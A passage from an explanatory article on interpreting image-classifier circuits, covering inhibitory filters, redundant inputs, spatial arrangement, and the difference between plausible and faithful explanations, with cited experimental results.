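The last premise is that the diagram shows how the parts combine. Most diagrams show parts that add up, such as feathers and a branch leading to "bird on a branch", but a class score also includes evidence against the class. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (2019) sorts the filters feeding a class into positive and negative by the sign of their weights. For "sand snake", the strongest negative filters have nothing to do with how the snake looks, so nobody would guess them from a picture of one.

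Some methods discard negative evidence. Kwon and colleagues replace every negative effect with zero, and the positive rule in relevance propagation ignores negative contributions. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a method that keeps the signs can miss this evidence. Researchers usually trace a class on its own pictures. If a filter helps to recognise Irish setters by detecting the absence of Sussex spaniel features, those features are missing from the setter pictures and so contribute nothing.

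Suppose a filter computes ReLU(setter − spaniel), where each term measures the features of that breed.

| Picture | Setter features | Spaniel features | Output | Output without the negative link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sussex spaniel | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The negative link contributes nothing on the setter, and removing it there has no effect, but on the spaniel it is the only thing that stops the filter from firing. Inhibition is often what makes a filter specific, so the premise about combination is connected to the one about specificity. Tests on a class's own pictures can't detect the loss of this inhibition.

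Hesse and colleagues measured how common this is in the last filter layer of two networks. For each channel, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was a random one, one that excites the channel, or one that gives it the lowest activation. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
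| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch had little effect, so the large drop isn't just a reaction to a damaged picture. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues looked more closely at channels important for particular classes. In their examples, features of one dog breed inhibit a channel that responds to a similar breed. For instance, Leonberger features inhibit a channel that helps to detect border collies. They chose these examples to illustrate a pattern they saw repeatedly, but they didn't count how often it occurs.

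Their experiment with skin lesions shows that the omission can have practical consequences. They trained networks on pictures in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction discouraged the networks from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When they put patches beside malignant lesions, the networks recognised only 17% of them, because they still treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Discouraging that as well raised the figure to 43%. A chain traced from malignant pictures alone would not have revealed the problem, since none of them had a patch.

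The remedy is to trace the score for one class on pictures of other classes, where the inhibiting features are present. Hesse and colleagues also recommend generating the picture that a filter responds to least. Both are easy to add to existing methods, though tracing every class's score on pictures of every other class would take a lot of computation.

### Both, either, and in what arrangement

Two arrows into a node don't show whether the node needs both inputs or just one. "Wheels" and "windows" leading to "car" could mean that either is enough, or that neither is enough alone. Removing filters one at a time can't reveal inputs that can stand in for each other, as with P and Q earlier. A researcher can find these by switching off all the filters and adding them back one at a time, but needs both tests to tell the cases apart.

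If neurons acted independently, the effect of a group would equal the sum of its members' effects. In the three models in Yavuz's experiment, groups had about 80% of the effect that this sum predicts, which suggests some overlap in what the neurons do. Only about 1% of neuron pairs interacted strongly. A list of individual contributions would describe those groups fairly well. It is an open question whether the same is true of filters in a classifier, and the circle and boundary detectors in InceptionV1 are reasons to doubt it.

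The weights into InceptionV1's car detector produce a stronger response when windows appear above wheels, but a typical chain gives each link a single number, which would be the same if the wheels were on the roof. Readers can't safely fill in the arrangement from their own knowledge of cars, because the network may not rely on it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Brendel and others in which classifiers with no information about the order of a picture's regions performed competitively on ImageNet. A network can therefore score well by finding the right parts anywhere in the picture.

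A reader who sees "wheels" and "windows" leading to "car" will probably imagine a car with its parts in the usual places, but the network might also classify a jumble of those parts as a car. The grids of weights can show that one filter responds more strongly to features in certain positions. To find out whether the final decision depends on position, someone has to rearrange the parts in the picture and see whether the classification changes.

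### Convincing is not the same as faithful

People fill gaps in an explanation without noticing, so their approval of it is weak evidence about the network. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it describes what the network did. Kwon and colleagues tested both, and their results show why the two need separate tests.

Kwon and colleagues showed chains to 33 people, who rated them on three scales from 1 to 5. The chains averaged 3.65 for relevance to the picture, 4.0 for how well they covered its different concepts, and 4.45 for how well a chain traced from several pictures represented them. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the chains captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the concept graphs of Kowal and colleagues.

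The participants could judge only whether it made sense for one set of pictures to lead to another, since they couldn't see what the network was doing. Kwon and colleagues' method already selects for links that make sense in this way, because it accepts a link only if the two filters share enough of their most activating pictures. People would therefore be unlikely to find many of the surviving links odd.

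Relevance received the lowest rating, 3.65. Kwon and colleagues think this is because the chains included backgrounds and other details as well as the main object. If the network uses the background, including it makes the chains more faithful, even though people rated them lower for it.

The evidence for faithfulness comes from switching filters off. Kwon and colleagues removed either the chains or an equal number of random units from the convolutional networks and three transformers, then measured accuracy.

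| Network | Intact | Without random units | Without the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.6% | 77.2% | 58.5% |
| Swin-T | 81.9% | 81.3% | 36.9% |
| CLIP | 62.2% | 59.8% | 23.8% |

These drops show that the units matter, which a survey can't show. But like the other tests that remove whole chains, this one doesn't test the particular links that people approved of.
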